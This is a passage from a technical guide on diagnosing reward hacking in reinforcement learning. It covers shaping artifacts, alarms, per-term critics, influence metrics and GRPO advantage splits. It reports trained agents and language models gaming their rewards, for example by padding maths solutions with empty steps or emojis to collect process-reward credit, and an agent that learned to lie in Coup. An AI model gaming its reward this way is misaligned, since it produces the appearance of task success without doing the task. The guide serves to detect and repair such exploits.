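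The evidence that an agent is exploiting the shaping reward F is strongest if F rises as success falls within the same run. If success was never above zero, the agent may be exploiting F, or it may be partway through learning the task, with F rewarding real progress. Agents that learn properly also collect more shaping reward as they improve, at least at first.

**A bonus fires more often than the task needs.** Opening one door with one key takes one pickup, so thirty pickups per episode in a log need explaining. In another function that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent received 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 per step for holding the key. Holding the key for 45 steps therefore gave as much reward as both milestones together. The per-step bonus looks negligible in the code, and its total only becomes clear from counting how often the agent receives it.

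Counts from one episode of the intended behaviour, produced by a person or a script, are useful for comparison. Even then, the exploit can go unnoticed. In Leike and colleagues' boat race, an agent that steps on and off one arrow tile triggers the tile reward as often as one that sails laps. A separate count for each tile would show the difference, as would net progress around the track.

**When task reward rises but the success metric does not**, the exploit probably comes from the base objective. osrbot's *Design Notes*, from a small walking-robot project, describe a reward for forward velocity measured relative to the robot's own body. A robot walking in a circle is always moving forward by that measure, so if the designer counts forward velocity as the task reward R, R climbs while distance covered towards a target does not. The project added a penalty for turning.

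The metric may also be wrong. Before rewriting R, the designer should watch a few episodes that score well on R and badly on the metric. If the agent is clearly doing the task, the metric needs fixing.

**Low reward from every term and a low success rate** suggest a learning failure. To judge whether the rewards are low, the designer needs to compare the agent's returns with those the intended behaviour would get under the same terms. An environment bug may instead make one term jump to a value that should be physically impossible, or become infinite. mjlab reports which reward term produced an invalid value, which narrows the search to one calculation.

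Sometimes the returns and per-term statistics all look good and the behaviour is still wrong. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. With a reward written by Eureka, the humanoid threw the package. The benchmark counted this as a success because it checked only whether the package arrived. Lee and colleagues argue that Eureka could not tell different failures apart because they can have nearly the same returns and per-term statistics.

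In their own system, a vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text, watches the episodes and scores each stage of the task. On four humanoid tasks, the system had a success rate comparable to Eureka's but followed the instructions more closely, as judged by another vision-language model. For a designer doing the job by hand, the lesson is to save some videos with the numbers, including some of episodes that count as successes.

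### An automatic alarm and its errors

Wang and colleagues built an automatic alarm for the first pattern. They train the agent for a 500-episode trial, or probe, then compute the mean shaped reward per episode and the success rate. The alarm fires if the mean reward exceeds 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. A language model then receives the warning and revises the shaping code. With the bonus of 0.02 per forward step, an average of 26 forward steps per episode is enough to exceed the reward cutoff.

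Because the alarm uses the total, it can't separate F from R. An agent that exploited a flawed task reward without any shaping would also set it off. Replacing the total with the return from F would make the alarm more specific, if the designer has already decided which terms belong to F.

The alarm can also fire when there is no exploit. At one stage of the DoorKey example, the language model had raised the milestone bonuses to 0.5. An agent that regularly picked up the key and opened the door, but had not yet learned to reach the goal, would collect about 1.0 per episode with no successes. That agent is making progress and needs more training. The counts would show that it received each bonus only once per episode, which the mean reward can't show.

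To test how much the alarm mattered, Wang and colleagues reran the procedure without it three times per task, using different random seeds. Success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor, another grid world, but only from 93% to 95% on DoorKey-8×8. They interpreted the KeyCorridor result as a sign that false alarms had led the language model to damage rewards that were working. They still kept the alarm, partly as a "modest" safeguard on the UnlockPickup task, although success there was also slightly higher without it, at 25% against 21%.

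This experiment is weak evidence for false alarms, though they are plausible. In the same series, Wang and colleagues removed a separate warning about stalled learning, which could not have fired in a 500-episode probe, yet KeyCorridor success dropped from 71% to 18%. If removing an inactive component can coincide with a 53-point drop, three seeds are too few to establish the cause of a 29-point rise.

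They also varied the alarm's two thresholds, with up to five seeds per setting, and the length of the probe, with three. The figures are mean success rates, in the order of the settings:

| What changed | Settings | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward cutoff | 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 | 80%, 94%, 99% | 74%, 53%, 48% |
| Success cutoff | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 90%, 95%, 86% | 47%, 35%, 32% |
| Probe length, in episodes | 300, 500, 800 | 67%, 100%, 98% | 49%, 40%, 100% |

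Raising the reward cutoff and lowering the success cutoff both make the alarm harder to trigger. If false alarms were the main problem on KeyCorridor, success should have risen with both changes, but it rose only with the lower success cutoff and fell with the higher reward cutoff. Standard deviations across seeds were between 36 and 49 points, so neither trend is reliable. At most, the results show that no single pair of thresholds suits both tasks.

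A short probe may end before a slow learner has its first successes, and the alarm can't distinguish that agent from one that will never succeed. With 300 episodes, one of the three DoorKey seeds ended at 0% while the other two succeeded. All three KeyCorridor seeds reached 100% with 800 episodes.

These experiments measure how well agents performed after a language model had acted on the alarms, so a correct alarm followed by a bad rewrite would count against the alarm. None of them compares individual alarms with what the agent was doing, so a designer who wants the alarms' error rate would have to watch a sample of runs and label them.

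The clearest false alarms came on two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Both have dense rewards, given for speed at every step, and no yes-or-no success criterion, so the code recorded a success rate of zero while the mean reward was around 2,000. The alarm went off at every revision, and the language model responded by removing shaping terms that had been useful.

Wang and colleagues switched the alarm off for these tasks and instead compared the mean return in the two halves of the probe. Their replacement gives a warning if the return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. It ended the false reward-hacking warnings but did not reliably improve performance. Mean return rose from 2,040 to 2,215 on HalfCheetah, well within the variation between runs, and fell from 525 to 472 on Hopper. Hopper agents that trained for longer on the default reward reached 882. The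 original kind of alarm is useful on a dense-reward task only if it has a real success metric to track, such as distance covered without falling.

### What can hide the pattern

**Clipping and normalisation** change the reward after it leaves the environment and before it reaches the learning algorithm. Suppose R gives 10 at the goal, F gives 1 for touching a key, and the training code clips each step's reward to a maximum of 1. A log taken before clipping records 10 for the goal and 1 for the key, but the learning algorithm receives 1 for each. An agent that can touch the key repeatedly then has little reason to go on to the goal.

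Normalisation usually divides the reward by a running estimate of its spread. The same event can then earn a different reward early and late in training, and a per-term curve may rise or fall even though the agent has not changed. MO-Gymnasium has wrappers that clip or normalise one component without changing the others, so the balance between terms can also shift. The designer should log the reward before and after any such step, which is why the pseudocode has a separate total for the reward received.

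**Multiplied terms** don't split into per-term returns. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.ant* computes a walking robot's reward as the product of three factors, for gentle control, forward speed and standing. If we consider only speed and standing, values of 0.5 and 0.4 give a reward of 0.2, which is 0.8 below the maximum. Perfect standing alone would add 0.3 and perfect speed alone would add 0.2. Those gains total 0.5, so they don't account for the full 0.8.

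The designer can log each factor and treat the product as a single term. If one factor is the task reward R and the rest are guidance, the designer can also define F as the total minus R. The total is then exactly R + F, but F may be hard to interpret because it changes whenever R does.

A gated term applies only under some condition. For example, a robot might be rewarded for lifting its feet only while it has a command to walk. A zero in the log might then mean that the robot kept its feet down or that it had no command to walk. Recording the condition as a separate yes-or-no value distinguishes the two cases and lets the designer compare how often the robot earned the reward with how often it could have.

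Averages can hide an exploit that occurs in only some episodes. In the forum thread *How rllib train log the reward on tensorboard*, a user explains that the reward RLlib plots is a moving average over the last 100 episodes. Suppose the four-cell agent walks to G in 70 of those episodes and loops around C in the other 30. The mean return from F is then 1.11 and the success rate is 70%, which could look like an agent that is still learning. Wang and colleagues' alarm would not go off, because it requires a success rate below 20%.

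Averages over runs have the same problem. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 58.3% on DoorKey-8×8, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points over ten seeds, using shaping code that a language model wrote in one attempt. A spread that wide is possible only if most runs either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, so hardly any run had a success rate close to the mean.

Parallel training adds a bias towards short episodes. Suppose half the copies of the four-cell world start in a way that leads the agent to loop for 20 steps, and the other half start in a way that leads it to walk to G in 3. In 60 steps, a looping copy finishes 3 episodes and a walking copy finishes 20. The success rate averaged over finished episodes will be 87%, although the agent spends half its time in the loop.

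Saving one row per episode and delaying the averaging fixes all three problems. Plotting the return from F against the success metric, with one point per episode, separates a mixture into two clusters that the designer can inspect. If episodes differ greatly in length, weighting each one by its number of steps shows how much of the agent's experience the exploit takes up.

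## Measuring which term drives the agent's choices

The term that contributes the most reward may have no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the designer of the four-cell world adds a bonus of 5 on the first step of every episode, whichever way the agent moves. The bonus would be the largest entry in the log for both the walk to G and the loop around C, but it can't make one action better than another.

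A reward term can drive an agent's choices even when its logged value is zero. For example, a heavy penalty for falling may keep a robot from moving at all, and because the robot never falls, the logged penalty stays at zero. To find out which term drives a choice, the designer has to compare the value each term would have after different actions, including actions the agent didn't take.

### Splitting the value of an action

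The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If the reward is a sum of m terms with weights w₁ to w_m, Q splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + w_mQ_m(s, a)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected discounted return from term i alone. The equation holds because every episode's return is the sum of the returns from each term, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

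All the Qᵢ must describe the same policy, the one the agent follows. Some algorithms break this rule. HRA, for example, learns each Qᵢ as if the agent would go on to pursue only term i. In the four-cell world, moving from C to D would then be worth 0.9 in task reward (by continuing to G) plus 1.42 in bonuses (by returning to C and looping forever). The sum is 2.32, but no policy can earn more than 1.42 from C, because the agent can't both finish at G and loop forever.

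Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, found this error in a small grid world. An HRA agent directly below a treasure kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, but HRA's estimates for the other moves added gold from elsewhere to the value of the treasure. Their own algorithm picks the next action with the highest total value and updates every Qᵢ using that action. They proved that it converges to the correct values for each term when those values are stored in a table of states and actions.

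### One critic output per term

Many robotics algorithms are actor-critic methods. One neural network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates their value. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a paper from Sony AI and the University of Texas at Austin, give a recipe for splitting the critic:

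1. Give the critic one output per reward term.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual update, but with that term's reward only.
3. Add up the weighted outputs and train the actor on the sum.

The agent still optimises R + F, so the designer can use the split critic without changing the problem.

In practice the split makes learning harder. MacGlashan and colleagues applied it to soft actor-critic (SAC), and their simplest version did worse than ordinary SAC. SAC keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate to counter overestimation. Taking the lower estimate separately for each term makes the total too low, so the researchers took all the terms from whichever critic had the lower total. They also rebalanced the updates when terms would change the network in conflicting ways. With both changes, the agents matched or slightly beat SAC across eight simulated tasks. On one task, though,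 training ran at 26 steps per second, compared with 174 for SAC and 142 for the split version without rebalancing.

### The influence metric

Ideally, a term's influence in a state would be the distance between the best action there and the best action after deleting the term and solving the whole problem again. Doing this at every step takes too much computation, so MacGlashan and colleagues replace the full solution with one small improvement to the current policy.

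Their metric is for continuous actions, such as a motor torque. Let ā be the action the policy currently chooses and Q₋ᵢ the weighted sum of all the values except term i's. Then

Iᵢ(s) = λ ‖∇Q(s, ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā)‖

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action (the direction in which a small change of action raises the value fastest), ‖ ‖ is its length and λ is a step size. Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by wᵢQᵢ, so the formula reduces to λ|wᵢ| ‖∇Qᵢ(s, ā)‖. In other words, a term's influence is how steeply its value changes as the action changes. To compare terms, divide by the total:

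Îᵢ(s) = Iᵢ(s) / (I₁(s) + … + I_m(s))

Suppose a little more torque raises a robot's expected forward reward at a rate of 3 and its expected energy penalty at a rate of 1, and leaves its expected survival bonus of 200 unchanged. The normalised influences of these terms are 75%, 25% and 0%. The survival bonus makes up most of the value but doesn't affect the choice of torque.

A correct potential-based term has the same discounted return from a given state whatever the agent does, so its measured influence is zero when the critic is accurate. If the measured influence stays well above zero late in training, either the critic is inaccurate or the term is not working as intended.

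If the metric compares only R with F, it can give each an influence of 50%, whatever the cause of the behaviour. This happens when the policy has settled on the action with the highest Q and that action is not at the limit of its range. The gradients of the terms then cancel, so if there are only two, they must be equal and opposite. It is better to keep the individual bonuses and penalties separate and to look at the direction of each gradient as well as its length.

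### Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker

In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad without wasting fuel. MacGlashan and colleagues split its reward into nine terms, including a reward for landing, a penalty for crashing, and shaping terms for position, angle and velocity. They averaged each term's normalised influence over ten training runs. The three shaping terms kept a large share of the influence throughout training. The sparse landing reward had little influence early on, while the crash penalty's influence started high and then declined.

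They took this as a sign that the agent might rely too much on shaping. Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen the same pattern with different algorithms. Near the landing pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most, the velocity and distance terms decided whether the agent fired its main engine.

But these agents did learn to land. Shaping is supposed to guide the steps before a sparse reward arrives, so its large influence may only mean that it is working. The designer can use this finding to decide which terms to suspect if landings start to fail, but it is not by itself evidence of a shaping artifact.

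The diagnosis was more useful in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a two-legged robot has to cross ground with pits and other obstacles. The robot earns reward for moving forward and is penalized for falling, with smaller terms for motor use and head movement. A robot that moves at random falls much more often than it walks. Early in training, the fall penalty had more influence than the forward reward, the critic predicted almost no forward reward, and the agent stood still.

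Standing still earns less than walking, so this was a learning failure, though a single term seems to have caused it. MacGlashan and colleagues started the weight of the fall penalty at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Over ten runs, agents trained this way made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps than agents with a constant weight. This is better evidence than the influence plot alone, because the researchers changed the suspected term and the behaviour changed as they predicted. The constant-weight agents eventually learned good policies too, so the penalty only delayed learning.

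Influence also varies within an episode. In one run of a trained walking robot, the forward reward had the most influence until the robot was about to fall into a pit. The fall penalty then had the most influence until the robot had steadied itself, and again later when it got stuck at an obstacle. An average over the episode would have hidden both shifts, so a designer should plot influence at each step of an episode that contains the exploit.

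### Comparing two actions

When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, there is no gradient to take, but subtraction works just as well. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a reward difference explanation as the list of differences

Δᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) = Qᵢ(s, a₁) − Qᵢ(s, a₂)

with one entry per term. A positive entry is a reason to prefer a₁ and a negative entry is a reason to prefer a₂.

Suppose an agent in a four-cell environment turns back at C but would go on to G if it were at D. Turning back returns it to C on its second step, which is worth 0.27 after discounting. Each further lap is worth 0.81 times the previous one, so the series adds up to 1.42.

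| Action at C | Bonus, F | Task reward, R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back to S | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Go on to D | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Difference | +1.42 | −0.90 | +0.52 |

The bonus favours turning back and the task reward opposes it. Without the bonus the choice reverses, as expected with a shaping artifact. If the task reward also favoured the bad action, the designer would have reason to suspect a flaw in the base objective. The arm trained only on grasping should show this second pattern, if flipping the brick triggered its reward.

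The list gets hard to read with a dozen terms, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. If an action has advantages of 3, 2 and 0.5 and disadvantages totalling 4, the terms worth 3 and 2 are enough, and the designer can start with those.

Knowing when the rewards would arrive can also help. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method by splitting each term's value by future time step. For the agent at C, the 1.42 would appear as an endless series of shrinking rewards and the 0.90 as a single reward. A milestone bonus that arrives many times suggests a loop.

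One state is weak evidence, so the designer should repeat the comparison over many. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, made a similar comparison with an agent that plays Coup, a card game in which players may lie about their cards. They trained the agent only to win, but had it learn a separate value for successful lies. They recorded its actions over 5,000 games, then calculated what it would have chosen with a different weight on lying. In further games, a weight of 1 made it lie up to 70% of the time and win less often. Negative weights nearly eliminated lying and hardly affected its win rate.

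A designer could replay saved episodes of an exploit in the same way, set the weight of the shaping term F to zero, and count how often the agent's preferred action changes.

### Where the estimates mislead

**These measurements describe one policy.** The agent in the table is not fully trained. From D, it could earn 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.42 = 1.58 by going back to C, which is more than the 1 for reaching G. Once it learns this, going from C to D leads back to the bonus, so both actions at C are worth 1.42 in bonus and 0 in task reward, and every difference is zero. A designer who looked only at C would conclude that neither term mattered. The terms now conflict at D, where going back is worth 1.58 in bonus and going on is worth 1 in task reward.

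For the same reason, these values don't predict what the agent would learn without F, which can only be found by retraining without it. If the designer sets the bonus to zero in this trained agent, the agent has no preference between the two actions at C and may never get to D, whereas an agent retrained on R could learn to walk straight to G. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Keane and colleagues note that their agent can't adjust its policy to the new weights.

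The critic can be wrong, especially about actions the agent rarely takes, which are often the ones the designer most needs to know about. If the four-cell agent has never reached G, its critic may estimate the task reward for going on from C as 0 instead of 0.9. The table would then show no difference in R between looping and going on, when going on actually earns more.

Splitting the critic makes some errors easier to see. In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the predicted crash penalty sometimes rose above zero, which is impossible for a penalty. The predicted landing reward was also wrong in the last moments of an episode. The simulator gave this reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations did not change in between. Adding the time since the craft had stopped moving to the critic's inputs raised the correlation between predicted and actual returns over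 the last 25 steps from 0.52 to nearly 1.

The designer can make the same checks by comparing each output with the discounted sum of that term's subsequent rewards in the log. This tests the critic only on actions the agent took. To test the alternatives, the designer can force the other action at a few states, let the policy continue and record the reward from each term.

**Many algorithms have no Q-function.** PPO, a common choice for legged robots, usually learns only V(s), the expected return from a state before the agent chooses an action. V(s) has no gradient with respect to the action, so the influence metric doesn't apply directly.

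### Per-term advantages in robots and language models

The nearest substitute is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. PPO estimates it from the rewards that followed the action. Like Q, the advantage splits into one part per reward term. The split covers only actions the agent tried, but it shows which terms push the policy towards each of them.

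Several recent robotics systems already compute such splits, usually to improve learning. *APEX* (2025) gives a legged robot one value output for the task and another for imitating an expert's style, and computes an advantage for each. *SLAC* (2025) learns a separate Q-function for each reward term on real robots and updates each part of the action using only the terms that part can affect. The groups don't always match R and F. *TactileStep* (2026), on walking humanoids, groups its reward terms by whether they give reward continuously or rarely, so a designer would have to regroup them before using them for diagnosis.

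Language-model training often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that this advantage splits exactly into one part per reward term. Each part is the term's reward minus that term's group mean, divided by the same standard deviation as the full advantage.

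Here is an invented group of four responses. R is a correctness reward, and the two shaping terms are a bonus of 1 for correct formatting and a bonus for length. The last four columns leave out the shared denominator, which doesn't affect the signs.

| Response | Correct | Format | Length | Correct, centred | Format, centred | Length, centred | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
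| Right, medium | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Wrong, medium | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.3 | +0.8 |

The format bonus is the largest reward term on average, but it contributes nothing to the advantage because every response gets it. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that a constant reward always cancels out of the GRPO advantage. The length bonus makes training favour the long wrong answer and discourage the short right one. The advantage averages zero across the right answers and across the wrong ones, so the group as a whole doesn't push the model towards correctness.

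In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) use the term "advantage priority inversion" for cases where a secondary reward reverses the sign that the main reward gives the advantage. This happens in the first and last of the four rows. Counting inversions in each batch would give a designer a simple measure of how often F reverses the sign set by R. Yuan and colleagues add that lowering the weight of the secondary reward makes inversions rarer but can't rule them out.

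The weights in the code are a poor guide to each term's influence. *CORA* (2026) warns that the term with the larger spread within a group may dominate the advantage. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard test by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to a short answer being much easier to produce than a correct one.

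Liu and colleagues normalise each reward separately before adding them, as *APEX* does with its two groups. This can improve training, but the agent then no longer optimises R + F with the designer's weights. For diagnosis, it is safer to leave training unchanged and only record the centred terms.

The recording has to start early. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the score another model gave its reasoning, with no separate reward for a correct answer. Accuracy rose to 44% at first, but then the responses grew longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps as the score reached its maximum of 1.0. They attribute this to long wrong answers receiving some credit, scoring above their group's average, and so becoming more common.

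By the end of such a run, nearly every response has the maximum score, so the centred score is close to zero. The term that caused the collapse then seems to have no effect, and only records from earlier in training would show its influence.

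## Scoring the same behaviour under each reward

The designer can calculate returns directly from a few saved episodes instead of relying on a critic's estimates. They take the suspect behaviour and a behaviour that does the task, and score both under R, F and R + F.

Scoring the same behaviour under each reward takes the least work of any test that changes the reward, because it requires no training. It holds the behaviour fixed, so it shows whether an exploit would still score well without the shaping term, but not whether an agent would still learn it.

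The intended behaviour can be a human demonstration, a scripted solution, or an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the agent saved partway through training) that still did the task. The designer should score both the intended and the suspect behaviour with the reward code used in training, including any counters and timers. If a bonus is available once per episode, for example, the code has to process each episode from its first step. The recalculated total for the suspect behaviour should match the logged reward.

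### The gap identity

For any reward, let Δ be the expected return of the suspect behaviour minus the expected return of the intended one. Returns are sums, so the gaps add up as well:

Δ(R + F) = Δ(R) + Δ(F)

The gap in shaped return equals the gap in task return plus the gap in shaping return. If the total gap is positive, the training reward favours the suspect behaviour, and the signs of the other two gaps show which term is responsible.

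| Total gap, Δ(R + F) | Task gap, Δ(R) | Shaping gap, Δ(F) | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Zero or negative | Positive | Shaping artifact |
| Positive | Positive | Zero or negative | Base flaw |
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Both terms at fault |
| Negative | Any | Any | Learning failure |

In the four-cell example, the looping agent enters C on its first step and every second step after that. Each bonus is worth 0.81 times the one before, so an agent that loops forever earns 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.579. The agent that walks to G gets one bonus at the start and the task reward two steps later.

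| | Task reward, R | Bonus, F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops around C | 0 | 1.579 | 1.579 |
| Walks to G | 0.81 | 0.300 | 1.110 |
| Gap | −0.81 | +1.279 | +0.469 |

The loop loses 0.81 in task reward and gains 1.279 in bonuses, so it is a shaping artifact. Lowering the bonus helps repair it by narrowing the gap in total reward, which reaches zero at a bonus of 0.19, where both behaviours earn exactly 1.

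If the total gap is negative, the agent would have earned more reward by doing the task, as with the flipped Lego brick under the published reward values.

When a learning failure has a positive task gap, R favours the bad behaviour and only the shaping discourages it. If the designer later fades out the shaping, as many do once an agent has learned the basics, the learning failure becomes an exploit.

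The table applies only if the environment works correctly. The simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground would have a positive task gap, which looks like a flaw in the base objective even though the simulator was at fault.

### Padded solutions in language-model training

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe an early case in language models in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained models to solve maths problems, and the task reward was given for a correct final answer. The shaping term came from a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a written solution between 0 and 1. A correct answer earned 5, so six extra steps scoring 0.9 each added more reward than getting the answer right.

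The trained model learned to write many short steps that did not help solve the problem. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9. It then wrote steps containing a single word or an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each. The return for this sample was 146.42, nearly all of it from step scores.

The training of the process reward model may explain why empty steps scored so well. Gao and colleagues labelled a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to finish the solution from that point reached the right answer, and an empty step rarely prevents that.

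To confirm the diagnosis, the researchers scored solutions they had constructed themselves. They took a correct solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards and lengthened it by adding nonsense steps such as "Step done", by repeating a middle step, or by repeating the last sentence. Under the step scores, the versions with nonsense steps and with a repeated middle step earned far more than the original. Repeating a middle step doesn't change the final answer, so that version and the original earn the same task reward, and the whole difference between them comes from the shaping term.

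The constructed solutions also made it possible to test fixes to the reward before training. A fixed penalty per step could still favour padding, and dividing the scores by the number of steps could still favour a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough.

Two other repairs worked better. One subtracts a threshold from every step score and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can never add reward. The other gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. When these are summed, every score except the first cancels. The shaping rewards of two solutions then differ by at most 1, which can't make up for the 5 that a wrong answer loses.

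They then trained a small model with each reward and tested it on MATH, a standard set of competition problems:

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90% |
| Correctness alone | 30.58% |
| Correctness and raw step scores | 11.16% after one pass through the data, then worse |
| Correctness and step scores with both repairs | 31.44% |

Training on correctness alone therefore improved the model, but adding the raw step scores made it worse than before training. With the repaired scores, accuracy was higher than with correctness alone on five of the six models tested, each time by less than one percentage point.

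### Later findings on step rewards

Later researchers found the same exploit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit, and it subtracts 0.3 from solutions that loop without reaching the answer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques learned to produce the same critique repeatedly. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, which is how a positive shaping gap and a negative task gap appear during training.

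In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame adding step scores together. Their summed version collapsed by training step 25, even when they added a correctness reward on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

Cheng and colleagues then made a solution's value depend on its lowest step score, which padding can't raise. This version reached 49.3% without a correctness reward, slightly above the 48.3% for correctness alone, and the two rewards together reached 53.3%. But without a correctness reward, it too failed at training step 270, when the model began to answer with "Thank you." or nothing. They explain that the process reward model scores each step without information about whether more steps will follow.

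Besides padding, steps that are plausible but wrong can also produce a positive shaping gap. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that these models give such steps too much credit. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured this by editing solutions and scoring them again. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the average score from one process reward model by 0.78, but from another by only 0.15. Rephrasing a solution without changing its content barely changed the score from either model.

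They also trained a small model on step scores alone, using hard competition problems. With one process reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, the score reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

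To find out what the first of these runs had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems and scored them again. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained model averaged 0.246. They attribute the part that disappeared, 43% of the gain from training, to style. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since the model still got almost every answer wrong.

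By contrast, their earlier rephrasing of ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores, so a designer who ran only that check before training would have concluded that style didn't matter. The two results come from process reward models of different sizes, which may account for some of the difference. Still, training can find weaknesses that a designer's own edits miss, so it is important to score the behaviour the agent learned.

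Models that check each step of a solution can also provide good rewards. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a model check every step but used only its final yes-or-no verdict as the reward, so extra steps added no reward by themselves. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on known correct answers.

The evidence for scoring individual steps is mixed. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that step scores are often better than whole-solution scores for choosing among finished answers, but that their advantage during training is less clear. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many kinds of process reward on three model sizes and finding none that helped.

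### Choosing the comparison

A positive total gap is weak evidence of a reward exploit if the intended behaviour was performed badly. Suppose a person steering a grid-world agent takes 40 steps to reach a goal worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the demonstration earns 0.016 in task reward, which almost any bonus would exceed. A quicker route might have earned more than the suspect behaviour, in which case the suspect behaviour is a learning failure. The designer should score several ways of doing the task and use the one with the highest average training return. Computing the optimal policy avoids this choice but is practical only in small problems.

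A negative gap is more conclusive, because a single successful behaviour that earns more than the bad behaviour shows that the reward doesn't favour the bad behaviour over doing the task. But the agent must be capable of that successful behaviour. If a script knows where a hidden key is and the agent can't see it, the comparison is unfair.

Comparing the suspect behaviour with a minimally changed version also helps. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends estimating the return of an episode that contains the undesirable behaviour, and then of the same episode with only that behaviour removed. If the episode with the behaviour has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. With text, the designer can edit the solution, but in a simulator they usually have to go back to just before the bad behaviour and continue with different actions, because cutting out part of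 a recording could leave a physically impossible jump.

The two comparisons can give different answers. One of the rewards that Rahman and colleagues tested gives 0.4 times the share of steps judged correct, plus 0.6 if the checking model accepts the whole solution. Suppose the checker rejects a solution but judges four of its eight steps correct. The solution earns 0.2, and adding eight trivial correct steps raises this to 0.3. Compared with a fully correct solution, which earns 1, the padded solution has a gap of −0.7 and looks like a learning failure. Compared with its own unpadded version, it has a gap of +0.1, all of it from the step scores. The designer would want to know the second gap as well as the first, because if the model can't yet solve a problem, all its attempts are wrong and training will favour the padded ones.

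### Noise, discounting and time limits

The gap identity holds exactly for any sample of episodes, however small, so gaps that add up may still be inaccurate. If each behaviour's return has a standard deviation of 2, ten episodes of each give a gap with a standard error of about 0.9, so the estimate of a true gap of +0.5 could easily be negative. With 200 episodes of each, the standard error falls to 0.2. Using the same start states and random seeds for both behaviours often reduces the noise further.

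Rare events are harder to score. If a reckless car crashes once in 200 trips, 50 recorded trips have a 78% chance of containing no crash. The measured task return will then be too high, and the designer may conclude that R favours reckless driving when R would penalise it if crashes were counted at their true rate.

Matching the start states also prevents a systematic error. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that, when episodes never end, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two behaviours only if they have the same distribution of start states. The shaping return is −Φ(s₀), so if the suspect behaviour starts where Φ is 0 and the demonstration starts where Φ is 2, a correct potential-based term will appear to favour the suspect behaviour by 2.

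**The discount factor** has to match the one used in training. In the four-cell example with γ = 0.8 instead of 0.9, the loop earns 0.833 and the walk earns 0.94. The total gap is −0.107, so the same loop would be a learning failure.

Time limits can also change which behaviour scores higher. If every episode stops after ten steps, the loop collects five bonuses worth 1.03 in total, which is less than the 1.11 for walking to G. With eleven steps, it collects a sixth bonus and scores more than walking to G. Some training code adds an estimate of future reward when it cuts an episode off, as if the episode had continued. In that case, the endless sum of 1.579 is the right score for the loop.

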